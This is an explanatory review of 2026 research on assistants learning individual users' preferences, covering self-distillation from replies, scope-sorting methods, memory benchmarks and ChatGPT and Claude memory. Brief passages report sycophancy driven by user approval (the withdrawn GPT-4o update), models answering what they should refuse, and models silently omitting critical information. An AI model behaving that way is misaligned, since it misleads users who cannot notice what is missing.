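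The researchers had replaced ChatGPT's answers in the training conversations with Llama's, so some complaints may not have matched the answers they followed. Filtering out poor rewrites and low-quality requests raised the gain on the user-based test from 2.5 points to 23.4.

Training on 1,268 users who contributed a few interactions each also worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten users. At least 90 of the 100 test users were not among those ten, so the result shows that ten people's replies are a poor guide to what everyone else wants. It isn't evidence against learning from one person in order to serve that same person.

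### Learning from hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on replies without a rewrite, a reward model or a rater. They use self-distillation, which here means training the model to say, without seeing the user's next message, what it would have said if it had seen that message.

Each interaction is a triple (x, y, o), where x is the conversation up to and including the latest request, y is the model's answer and o is the user's next message. The method has five steps:

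1. The model answers x with y. At each point it assigns a probability to the next token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. The user replies with o.
3. The same model receives x again, together with o and an instruction to use this future message as a guide. It doesn't write a new answer, but computes the probability it would now give to each token of y.
4. The two probabilities of each token yᵢ give a score: Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)].
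5. Training makes tokens with a positive score more likely and tokens with a negative score less likely.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer with YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." When the complaint is added to the model's context, the model still gives "YES" a high probability, but not the words after it. Suppose the probability of "YES" rises from 0.70 to 0.80 and that of the comma falls from 0.60 to 0.03. The scores are log(0.80/0.70) = 0.13 and log(0.03/0.60) = −3.00, so the model mainly learns to stop after "YES". A single low reward for the whole answer would have made "YES" less likely too.

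Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, on average, this update is the same as moving the model's predictions without o towards its predictions with o, which are held fixed. In one of their examples, a user asked for a more formal version of an email, and informal words such as "Hey" and "Just" got strongly negative scores. When the user instead changed the subject by asking for 27 × 4, all the scores were close to zero, so the model would have learned almost nothing from that reply.

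### The link to hidden reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues also connect the score to the hidden reward that CIRL assumes. They start with a noisily rational person who chooses her reply according to its value to her, r(x, y, o):

P(o | x, y) ∝ P(o | x) × exp(r(x, y, o))

They then assume that the model uses her reply as Bayes' rule would:

π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) × P(o | x, y)

Under these assumptions, the score of a whole answer is log [P(o | x, y) / P(o | x)]. Its average over the replies she might send is

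r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where r(x, y) is the average of r(x, y, o) over those replies. Z(x, y) is the average of exp(r(x, y, o)) over the replies people send to x in general. The proposition therefore says that self-distillation maximises the person's hidden reward, apart from the term log Z.

Kleine Buening and colleagues call the assumptions clearly idealised and offer the result as an interpretation. Even so, the link is weak, because Z depends on the answer and can cancel out the reward. If one answer is worth 5 more to the user than another, regardless of her reply, then r and log Z are both 5 higher for that answer, so the two answers get the same average score.

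The Bayesian assumption also gives the wrong result in the YES or NO example. The user would be unlikely to complain after a plain "YES", so the complaint is evidence that the model gave a long answer, and Bayes' rule would raise the probability of the long answer. The real model lowers it, because it processes the message as a complaint that calls for a better answer. The method therefore depends on how well a language model interprets replies, which only experiments can show.

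### Results on logged conversations

For the main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used a curated set of about 20,000 WildChat conversations that showed signs of feedback. Excluding the roughly 6,000 without a follow-up message left 14,000 conversations and around 50,000 triples. The researchers also trained on a random WildChat sample of the same size. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

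| Test | Before training | Curated conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended requests | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval, instructions a program can check | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge and reasoning | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were small, but training on the curated conversations improved the results on every test. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got slightly worse at maths and coding. Two models from another family improved only a little. When Qwen3-4B was instead trained to imitate the logged answers, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9, so the improvement didn't come from copying ChatGPT.

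Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in an independent rerun, *Different Feedback, Different Updates*. They applied self-distillation to 15,000 interactions from another dataset based on WildChat. Qwen3-8B got worse on all four of their tests, by about two to three points, and so did a larger model from a different company. They trained only a small adapter and used different conversations, either of which might explain the different result. It is still uncertain whether self-distillation on ordinary users' replies reliably improves a model.

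### Training for one simulated user

The same method can train a model for one person. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this with other language models playing the person instead of real users.

In one test, Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a simulated user who wanted them concise, casual and suitable for beginners. Qwen3-8B wrote the user's replies and judged whether this user would prefer the trained model's summary or the original model's for 256 new requests. The trained model won more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions (about three updates, with 16 interactions per batch) and more than 95% after 200. Training did at least as well as giving the original model a full description of the user's preferences.

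In another test, the user's preferences switched to their opposites after 250 interactions, and the model quickly reversed what it had learned. It adapts faster than an exact Bayesian learner with a fixed θ, because recent replies can override earlier ones. A series of careless replies might therefore erase a preference that hadn't changed, but the researchers didn't test this.

The third test introduced three preferences in sequence, against emojis, filler praise, and long or heavily formatted answers, with 500 interactions for each. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, played both the user and the judge because smaller models were too unreliable. Qwen3-8B kept following the earlier preferences as it learned the later ones, so it showed no catastrophic forgetting among the three. However, the preferences were easy to combine, since short, plain answers satisfy all of them.

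The simulated users gave feedback much more often than real people do, and their feedback was much more useful. They had instructions to respond to every answer, briefly, and only about the preferences in their profile. At the 27% rate of feedback in WildChat, a typical user would have to send about 190 messages to give feedback 50 times. Li and colleagues also checked whether the first reply to each task was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. In their simulated data, 97.0% of these replies met all three conditions, compared with 50.4% in real conversations.

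The judge considered only style, so a model could have scored well with short, friendly summaries that were wrong. The tests also could not show whether the model applied a preference too widely, because each preference applied to every request. A harder test would involve a user who wants short emails to colleagues and long ones to clients. Self-distillation has no explicit way to represent that difference, and which requests a lesson affects depends on how the network generalises.

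Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could also train a model to behave unsafely through their replies, because the method doesn't distinguish harmful from useful feedback. They suggest adding principles to the instruction that accompanies the user's message, so the model interprets feedback in light of those principles.

### Noise in real replies

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) are more sceptical about training on real replies. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found that feedback made up more than half of the messages later in a conversation, and that most of it was negative. When they asked GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback, it found only 36%.

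Praise was a poor guide to quality. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and users often praised a model for answering something it should have refused, so rewarding praised answers could make a model less safe. Approval from ordinary users can also mislead training, as it did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew (see the later section).

Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model write new answers to requests that had led to complaints, either from scratch or using the complaint. A reward model rated the answer that used the complaint higher in only 19% of comparisons. When the reward model was also given the complaint, this rose to 48%, still no better than starting from scratch. Training on the answers that used complaints improved results on short test questions but not on longer, more complex requests.

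In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the automatic judges are at fault. They had two models revise answers with and without the user's feedback, then used another model to check whether each revision had fixed the problem.

| Answers | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| With errors the researchers inserted | Larger | 86.3% | 95.6% |
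| With errors the researchers inserted | Smaller | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| From real conversations | Larger | 70% | 89% |
| From real conversations | Smaller | 26% | 53% |

They then took cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and asked a judge that couldn't see the feedback to choose between the two revisions. In real conversations, the judge chose the one that fixed the problem only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. If a judge can't identify the problem, it may choose the answer with the better style.

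This could explain why the score in Liu and colleagues' experiment was as low as 19%, but not why it reached only 48% when the reward model could see the complaint. The evidence from real conversations is also less certain than the table suggests. In those conversations, the automatic check for whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human annotation (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors. Feedback does seem to help a model repair the answer it refers to, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't test whether training on it improves later answers.

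They also kept only feedback that should apply to everyone who makes the same request, which was 47.9% of what they found. For example, they left out a reply from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. A developer training one model for everyone has good reason to discard such replies as noise, but a user's personal assistant should probably remember them.

### Sorting feedback by scope

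Li and colleagues deal with scope before training. Their system, SLIFT, splits each reply into separate points and compares each point with the original request. It then assigns one of three labels:

| Label | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | Every fully valid answer to the request must satisfy the point | "I asked for two paragraphs", if she did |
| Spec | A valid answer may satisfy the point but doesn't have to | "Make it shorter", if she gave no length |
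| Null | The point gives no reliable direction for this request | "Now write me a poem" |

The same comment can therefore be a Fix after one request and a Spec after another. For Qwen3-8B, 19.4% of the feedback points in real conversations were Fixes, 42.9% were Specs and 37.7% were Null. By this standard, only about a fifth of the feedback should change the model's default behavior.

SLIFT trains two adapters, a generalist and a specialist, on top of a frozen model. The generalist learns from Fixes through self-distillation, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's predictions. The specialist learns from Specs. Given a new request and the generalist's answer, it either leaves the answer unchanged or proposes a small change, which the generalist then makes. The system can therefore learn, for example, to add an analogy only where it would help.

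These are the results for Qwen3-8B after training on 15,000 real interactions:

| Method | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 82.55 | 44.51 | 62.32 |
| Self-distillation on whole replies | 79.82 | 41.76 | 60.47 |
| SLIFT, generalist only | 84.40 | 47.02 | 62.15 |
| SLIFT, with Fixes and Specs both in the generalist | 82.94 | 44.63 | 62.19 |
| Full SLIFT | 86.44 | 47.68 | 62.15 |

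When the generalist learned from Specs as well as Fixes, nearly all the improvement disappeared, so the model did better ignoring Specs than turning them into defaults. The specialist also needed training examples in which it left the answer unchanged. Without them, the IFEval score fell to 72.18, well below that of the untrained model.

The same comparison on simulated feedback gave larger gains. Qwen3-8B's average score on MemoryBench, a benchmark of learning from past feedback, rose from 49.17 to 55.85 with SLIFT. Li and colleagues suggest that the gains were larger partly because the simulated feedback was clearer.

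SLIFT addresses scope across tasks, but not across people. Its training data combine many users' conversations without recording who said what. Under its training instructions, the specialist should keep a refinement only if the request or the answer makes it relevant, "without assuming an unobserved user preference". If a person always wants short emails to colleagues but doesn't say so in her request, SLIFT is designed not to assume that preference. A personal assistant would need to link each Spec to the person who gave it and the situations where she wants it applied.

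### Keeping corrections outside the model

In *Jev-DLC* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026), the system chooses from a list of options, and the user either accepts its choice or replaces it with another option. This "typed feedback" shows exactly which option the user prefers to another, unlike a free-form comment such as "not quite right". The method doesn't change the model's weights.

A frozen model scores the options, and the system adjusts the scores using a small record for each person. In the main test, this record is at most 324 bytes. It contains the number of times the person has chosen each category, two lists of 32 numbers that summarise their corrections, and two weights for combining this evidence.

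The counts favour categories that she has chosen before. With the researchers' settings, a category's score rises by 2 × log(count + 0.5), apart from a constant that is the same for every option. Three earlier choices therefore give a category an advantage of 2 × log(3.5/0.5), or about 3.9, over one she has never chosen. Each correction also updates the lists of numbers:

new list = old list + τ × (features of the preferred option − features of the rejected option)

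The system sets τ just high enough for the preferred option to win by a fixed margin, up to a limit. If that option would already win by the margin, nothing changes. Bajcsy and colleagues' robot arm used a similar rule after a push, but its adjustment had a fixed size.

Feng and colleagues tested the system on 711 decisions by 92 people about which of 15 tags to give a film. The feedback came from recorded labels, not from people using the system.

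| Method | Accuracy, averaged over people |
|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 39.44% |
| Last four interactions in the context | 42.40% |
| Count of past choices, weighted towards recent ones | 43.87% |
| Jev-DLC | 44.83% |

The more complex record beat a simple count by less than one percentage point, with a 95% interval from −1.29 to 3.43. The interval for its comparison with the last four interactions also includes zero, so the experiment doesn't show that the more complex record is better than either. But some record of past choices does help. For decisions made after at least two earlier pieces of feedback, Jev-DLC reached 56.07%, compared with 41.58% for the frozen model.

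The system did less well with less repetition. On news articles that changed every time, it gained only 1.7 points over the frozen model, and another personalisation method did better. On artificial data in which the person's preferences partly changed, it was no better than the frozen model.

Because the lessons are stored outside the model, deleting the record restores the frozen model's original choices exactly. But, as with a personal adapter, the user can't delete one mistake and keep the rest. The system also requires a list of options, so a user can use it to choose between three drafts but not to explain what is wrong with all three.

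### Comparison with CIRL

None of these experiments trained a model on one real person's replies over months. The large sets of real replies came from many users, while the tests with a single user relied on simulated people or recorded labels. The methods also leave out much of what CIRL includes:

| Method | Hidden reward | Explicit belief | Model of the person | Reason to ask | Reason to defer |
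|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL | Yes, set by θ | Yes, probabilities over θ | Yes, how she acts for each θ | Yes | Yes, while uncertainty makes her decision useful |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes, the preference behind the edits | No, a written description | Partly, her edits reflect her preference | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Partly, a score for each past turn | No | Partly, her reaction shows whether a turn was good | No | No |
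| RLHI | Partly, scores that depend on a profile | No, a written profile | Partly, the profile | No | No |
| Self-distillation | Only in the proposition | No | Only in the proposition | No | No |
| SLIFT | No | No | No | No | No |
| Jev-DLC | Partly, adjusted scores for the options | Partly, counts and summaries of corrections | Partly, she prefers the option she chose | No | No |

In CIRL, every reply is evidence about the same θ, so a correction in March can help explain one in June. RLHI's profile and Gao and colleagues' description also persist across conversations and each refer to one person. Self-distillation processes each triple separately. Its updates accumulate in the weights, but the method does not infer a single set of preferences that would explain all the replies.

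A model that has learned a tendency but has no explicit belief about what a person wants behaves differently from an assistant that has one. If an assistant is 60% sure that she wants short emails, and a wrongly short email is as bad as a wrongly long one, it should write a short email every time or ask her. A model that has learned to write short emails 60% of the time will write a long one 40% of the time. The model also doesn't record whether its tendency comes from two replies or two hundred. Jev-DLC's counts do contain some of this information, but they describe her past choices and not the reasons for them.

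None of the methods models when a user is teaching, when she is careless, or when she knows something the assistant doesn't. They rely mostly on a language model's general ability to interpret what people write. They also learn little when a user doesn't reply. If she reads an answer and leaves, self-distillation has no reply to train on, whether she was happy with the answer or gave up.

Self-distillation may even discourage questions. Suppose a person asks for an email, the model asks "Short or detailed?", and she answers "Short". With her answer in its context, the model would probably write the email immediately, so its question would get a low score even though the model learned her preference only by asking. The experiments didn't test this, but a CIRL assistant would value the question for revealing her preference.

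The methods also give the assistant no reason to defer to the user. A person can reject Jev-DLC's choice because the interface allows it, not because the system is uncertain and gives weight to her judgement. When SLIFT leaves an answer unchanged, it accepts the model's own draft without consulting the user. A developer can still require any of these systems to ask before sending an email, but would have to add that rule separately from the learning method.

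## Tests of what assistants do with remembered preferences

An assistant that stores its lessons as text, as ChatGPT's memory does, can fail a user even if it has correctly recorded everything she said. It may follow a preference she no longer has, apply a current preference where it doesn't belong, or miss one she never put into words. Researchers published benchmarks for each of these failures in 2026. Most give a language model a long history and then a new request, without changing the model's weights.

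### When an event changes a preference

People often don't announce that their tastes have changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes to discuss philosophy in the Socratic style. She then becomes a chief executive and wants direct frameworks instead, but never says so. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. An assistant that replies with Socratic questions has remembered what she said but hasn't updated its belief about what she wants.

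Real chats can't provide such a test, because nobody knows the user's true preference or when it changed. The researchers therefore used a program to set what a simulated user prefers on each date and which life events change those preferences. Language models then write six months of conversations to match. The user mentions the event without stating the new preference, although some later conversations express it. Each of the 4,245 test questions offers five replies that suit different preferences. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies suits the old one.

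The main test covered 25 models, all older than the current leaders. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores were this low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models all got wrong without the history. The types of error are more informative than the scores. Random choice among the wrong replies would have made 25% of errors outdated replies. The average was 29.2%, and every model was above 25%. Accuracy was 2.7 points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. Both effects are consistent but small, and most models did badly on unchanged preferences too.

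A smaller experiment isolates the problem better. For 200 questions, the researchers kept only the relevant conversations, which reduced the history from about 163,000 tokens to about 5,300. They used two much newer models:

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
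| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant text didn't help, so the length of the history wasn't the main obstacle. Stating the change helped a lot, which suggests that the models had found the evidence but failed to infer from it how the preference had changed. GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong after that, so it must also have had trouble matching replies to preferences.

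Accuracy was lowest when the models answered from their own notes, even though they had instructions to record changed preferences. When Claude Opus 4.5 received only the ten past messages that best matched the question's keywords, its accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2%. The keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%. A message about a promotion, for example, shares few words with a question about being liked.

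How far an event should shift the assistant's belief depends on how often events change what people want. Li, Paranjape and colleagues also surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks. Each participant named an experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, both at the start and two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The chance that any particular rating moved in this way was therefore between about 6% and 15%. An assistant that knows only that something has happened should usually keep the old preference as its best guess, and switch only if the details of the event point to a new one. The details in the benchmark usually do. When annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority picked the intended new preference for 86.7% of a sample of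 60 questions, though real events are probably less clear.

Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), an article written by an AI model, summarises a study that found a much larger gap. Nine models answered 27,720 items. They followed explicit changes of preference almost perfectly but caught only 2.2% to 13.3% of changes implied by an event, whereas people caught 93.3%. According to Barlark, the study found that long context wasn't the cause and extra reasoning didn't solve the problem. Some models worked out what the event meant for the user but were no more likely to act on it.

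Presenting the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation raised accuracy by 52 points, but it also caused the opposite error, in which models overrode preferences that users had stated explicitly. If the summary is accurate, the models can make the inference, but the framing determines how much weight they give to the user's first statement. A Bayesian assistant would weigh that statement by how likely the preference was to have changed, whether or not the exchange was called a test. The article doesn't describe the test items, so its figures deserve less weight than those from *HorizonBench*.

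*STALE*, another 2026 benchmark, also found a gap between retrieving updated evidence and acting on it. The best model scored 55.2%. Models often accepted an outdated assumption when the user's question contained it.

### Old preferences mentioned again

An assistant can miss even an explicit change of preference if the old preference comes up again. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says that visual material suits her best and later that she prefers reading. Near the end of the conversation, she mentions that "visual" was an earlier choice and no longer current. When the researchers asked for her latest learning style, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered "visual".

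The researchers generated dialogues about meals, music and learning, with 200 in each condition. When an old preference came up again close to the question, Qwen gave an outdated answer in 75.5% to 94.5% of cases. Some of those mentions could have meant that the user had gone back to the old preference. Marking them clearly as history reduced the error rate to 25.5% in one condition. Moving a clearly historical mention closer to the question, without changing its wording, raised the error rate from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, made no such errors in either position.

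A sentence saying that "visual" is out of date should never make "visual" more likely. Yet the model still encoded the current preference. Guo and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to identify the current preference. When Qwen gave an outdated answer, the probe assigned that preference an average probability of 84.8%, compared with 3% to 6% when the researchers shuffled the labels.

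They trace the error to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. In a simplified model with one current value and k old ones, the current value's share of the attention is

exp(s_c) / (exp(s_c) + k × exp(s_o))

where s_c is the attention score of the current value and s_o is the score of each old one. If all the scores are equal and there are three old values, the current value gets only 25% of the attention. To reach half, its score must be higher by log 3, or about 1.1. Redirecting attention towards the current value corrected most outdated answers without retraining, at least when the question asked for that value directly.

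The strongest models fail only on much harder versions of this task. With 256 old values for a single variable, GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 questions correctly. After reading logs of 2,048 interdependent operations, such as moving parcels between warehouse slots, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both answered all 40 when the researchers gave them the final state. Tracking a user who changes her mind about email length three times in a year is far easier.

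*HorizonBench* uses multiple choice, so it may underestimate how often an assistant relies on an outdated preference when it writes its own reply. On another benchmark, outdated preferences accounted for 82.1% of Qwen's mistakes in free-form answers, compared with 29.4% of its mistakes in multiple choice.

### Preferences that expire

A preference can also lapse when the reason for it is gone. Someone planning a trip to Lisbon wants tips on restaurants there, but probably not after she gets home. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) separate lasting preferences from short-term ones in 200 simulated digital lives. They started from more than a million social-media events over 30 days and used GPT-5.5 to add biographies, messages and chatbot conversations.

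Each simulated user's preferences are determined by counting evidence. An explicit action, such as a like or a comment, counts as one point, and an implicit one, such as watching most of a video, counts as half a point. A lasting preference requires 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit, while a short-term interest requires 3. Nearly 64% of the events are posts that the user scrolled past. A single skip is ignored because the user may have been busy, but many similar skips in a short time count as dislike.

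The underlying dataset builds each simulated user by drawing real events from the pooled histories of about ten people with similar interests. An apparent change of taste may therefore be a switch from one person's events to another's. Pooling protects privacy, but it makes the benchmark weak evidence about how one person's preferences change.

Jiang and colleagues found that current agents could solve only a limited part of the benchmark. They also looked for an effect they call the "over-personalization tax", in which a model that makes better use of personal information may also use it where it isn't wanted, such as by mentioning a user's hobby too often or revealing something sensitive. Adding a separate memory system increased such unwanted use in some models and reduced it in others.

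Each memory in *HabitusMem* (2026) contains a claim, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. The status lets the assistant distinguish three kinds of message that a simpler memory store might treat alike. "I never said that" corrects what the assistant believes happened, "I want longer emails now" changes the current preference, and "stop bringing up my diet" restricts the use of information that may still be true.

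### The right preference in the wrong situation

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether models set aside a still-valid preference only when the situation requires it. In one example, a user is at a market and wants advice on which coffee to get. The assistant knows that she drinks only single-origin coffee poured by hand. She has enough credit for that in one version, but only enough for the self-serve urn in the other. Her preference and request are the same in both, so the assistant has to change its answer based on her credit.

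The researchers built 1,227 such pairs from 45 preferences. GPT-5.5 wrote the situations, which varied in features such as who the recommendation was for, how much time the user had and how she felt. Testing in pairs prevents a model from doing well by always responding the same way. For example, an assistant that always applied the preference would be right in one situation of each pair but never in both.

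Eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, did the test in two ways:

| | Choosing from four replies | Writing their own reply |
|---|---|---|
| Got both situations right | 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs | 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs |
| Applied the preference in both | – | 71.0% to 92.0% of pairs |

The two columns have different scoring rules, so the gap between them doesn't exactly measure how much harder it is to write a reply than to choose one. But when models wrote their own replies, they often applied the preference in both situations, even for pairs where they had chosen both replies correctly. For example, when the user had little credit, Claude Opus 5 picked the cheaper coffee from the list, but when it wrote its own answer, it told her to skip the urn and have coffee later at another shop.

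The automatic judge counted this as a failure, though someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might disagree. In a sample of 200 pairs, two annotators agreed almost perfectly about when the preference should apply, but they didn't settle whether every answer like this one was bad. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that offered one option in case the preference applied and another in case it didn't. Excluding them makes the scoring clearer, but an assistant unsure how widely a preference applies may have good reason to offer both.

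Reducing the number of other memories from 15 to 4 didn't consistently reduce misuse, so the length of the list alone doesn't explain it. Telling Claude Opus 5 to consider whether a preference applies, as well as whether it is true, reduced its misuse from 11.5% to 3.6% when it chose from a set of options. The instruction had less effect when models wrote their own replies.

### Deciding and answering

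Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, investigated why models do worse when they write. A model has to determine whether a preference applies, decide whether to use it, and write an answer that follows that decision. A failure at any stage can put an unwanted preference into the answer, so the researchers measured each stage separately.

They tested open models of up to 31 billion parameters on existing benchmarks. One, BenchPreS, covers style preferences that may not suit formal writing. For example, a user who likes jokes in her messages probably doesn't want them in a letter to her bank. The table shows how often the models correctly left out an unsuitable preference, and how strongly such preferences appeared in their answers on a scale from 1 to 10.

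| Model | Correct, only deciding | Correct, deciding and then answering | Leakage, only answering | Leakage, deciding first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 84% | 19% | 9.33 | 8.62 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 79% | 66% | 9.04 | 6.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91% | 77% | 9.51 | 3.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99% | 90% | 9.44 | 1.83 |

When Gemma only had to decide whether a preference was suitable, it was right about 99% of the unsuitable ones, but when it only had to answer, it used nearly all of them. Making the decision explicit reduced this leakage for every model, though the decisions were worse when the models also had to answer. In 11 of 12 comparisons, models followed a wrong decision more often than they ignored a right one. Reasoning models showed the same pattern, and giving one of them a larger reasoning budget barely changed its leakage.

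The models still had the information they needed. Linear probes could tell from their internal activity which preferences applied, even while they were preparing an answer. Jang and colleagues then used signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two cases apart from how inclined they are to give one of the answers. They computed a score for each preference:

s = log P(apply) − log P(suppress)

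A positive s means the model leans towards applying the preference. The researchers compared prompts that asked only for decisions with prompts that also asked for a personalised answer afterwards, and recorded the scores before the model wrote that answer. Asking for the answer raised the scores, but applicable preferences still scored higher than inapplicable ones. A comparison with a prompt whose second step was to write "Task completed." showed that the increase didn't come simply from having a second task.

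Suppose, as an invented example, that a suitable preference has a score of 3 and an unsuitable one a score of −1. If the request for an answer adds 2 to both, they become 5 and 1, and the model applies both. The probability of applying the unsuitable preference rises from 27% to 73%. Subtracting 2 from every score would restore the right decisions. Jang and colleagues made this kind of correction, using a single number they estimated from separate examples. The correction reduced leakage and kept most of the suitable preferences in the answers.

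In Bayesian terms, adding 2 to the score is like multiplying the prior odds that a preference applies by about 7, whatever the situation. The evidence still shifts the odds correctly, but the prior is wrong. The error in *HorizonBench* is different, because a newer model could have all the relevant conversations and still fail to infer the change. A better threshold can fix the wrong prior but not the failure to infer the change. A general bias towards applying preferences doesn't fully explain Jang and colleagues' data either, because on BenchPreS Gemma also applied fewer of the suitable preferences when it had to decide and then answer.

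### Preferences nobody stated

Some preferences appear only in what a person does. To test whether models can infer them, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *JARVIS-Bench*, collected records from real people. In the final dataset, 42 participants logged their meals, work, exercise, shopping and other activities for 28 to 44 days. They also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about preferences in eight areas of life. The models had to predict those answers from one of five amounts of information:

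1. nothing about the participant
2. the first 14 days of events
3. all the events
4. all the events and a personal profile
5. all of that and a deliberately vague summary of what the survey revealed

This design shows how much each kind of evidence contributes to the model's belief. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. The best of 54 models reached 55.0% with all the events and 73.2% with the survey summary, which no real assistant would have. Events helped considerably more than the profile. What models learned in one area of life carried over unevenly to others, so an assistant may learn little from a user's shopping about how she likes to spend her evenings.

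The 55.0% is probably too optimistic for an assistant that sees only real behaviour. About half of the roughly 440 events per participant are synthetic. The researchers generated them to fill gaps in the logs and planted clues to the participant's preferences, using a summary of the survey answers that the models later had to predict. Removing the planted clues lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points even when models had the survey summary, and the loss could be larger without the summary. However, participants might answer some questions differently a month later, so even an assistant that understood them perfectly might not reach 100%.

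The benchmark also tests when an assistant should offer help, which it can mistime even if it knows the user's preferences. Participants marked moments when they would have wanted help, and the models had to predict them. Only 15 participants had suitable records for this test, with 254 events between them. Zhang and colleagues found that the models they tested were still weak at it, but they didn't test the strongest models.

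### Mistakes the user doesn't see

In all these benchmarks, the simulated or recorded user never responds to the assistant's mistakes, so the benchmarks can't measure how quickly an assistant recovers from them. A real user who wants a direct answer and gets a Socratic one can complain, and her complaint may provide the one sentence that helped the models most in *HorizonBench*. The benchmarks also can't show whether an assistant's replies gradually change what the user wants, because the user's history is complete before the test begins.

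A user can correct an assistant's mistakes only if she notices them. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tests what happens after a user asks for short answers and the assistant stores that preference. In later answers on unrelated topics, four of the five models left out critical information more often, by 5 to 14 percentage points. In 75% to 94% of these omissions, nothing in the answer indicated that information was missing. If the user doesn't object, an assistant that treats silence as approval will become more confident that she wants all its answers short.

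A mistake like this can last much longer in everyday use than in a benchmark. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI research tool to find only peer-reviewed work. The field then moved towards preprints and reports from AI labs, but the rule stayed in the tool's memory file. For months the tool left out some of the most useful new work without showing an error. Illingworth found the rule only by reading the file, after colleagues kept sending papers the tool had missed.

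## What has been observed in deployed assistants that learn from users

Illingworth could find the forgotten rule because the tool kept it in a file that people can read. ChatGPT and Claude also learn about individual users by storing information outside the model, but they differ in how much of it a user can inspect.

### What ChatGPT and Claude store

ChatGPT's first memory system, launched in April 2024, was a list of notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the model wrote them during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. A year later, OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that reviews past chats and compiles what seems useful, whether or not the user asked for it. In the 2026 version, this process also updates what it has compiled as time passes. For example, it later changes a memory that the user is going to Singapore in July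 to one that she went.

Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the results of OpenAI's tests of the 2025 and 2026 systems. The score for recalling facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, for following preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and for staying up to date from 52.2% to 75.1%. The Decoder gives an earlier score of 31.4% for following preferences, apparently for the original notes.

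One of OpenAI's examples tests whether a user who has said she is vegetarian gets vegetarian suggestions. An assistant could pass by applying every preference everywhere, the mistake *PairPref* found in most of the replies that models wrote themselves. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a real case. The reporter once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and ChatGPT has remembered ever since that the reporter doesn't care for them, although someone who had eaten lentils all week might have made the same request.

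Claude's memory consists of separate topics, which the model adds to during a chat. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes them as short files that the user can read, edit or delete. Each project has its own memory, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. This is a simple answer to the scope problem because a lesson from one project can't affect another, but the user may have to teach the same lesson twice.

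A ChatGPT user sees less, because both the memory summary and the list of sources below an answer can be incomplete. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete it. To remove it completely, the user has to find and delete it everywhere it is stored, which can include the summary, saved memories, old chats, files and connected apps.

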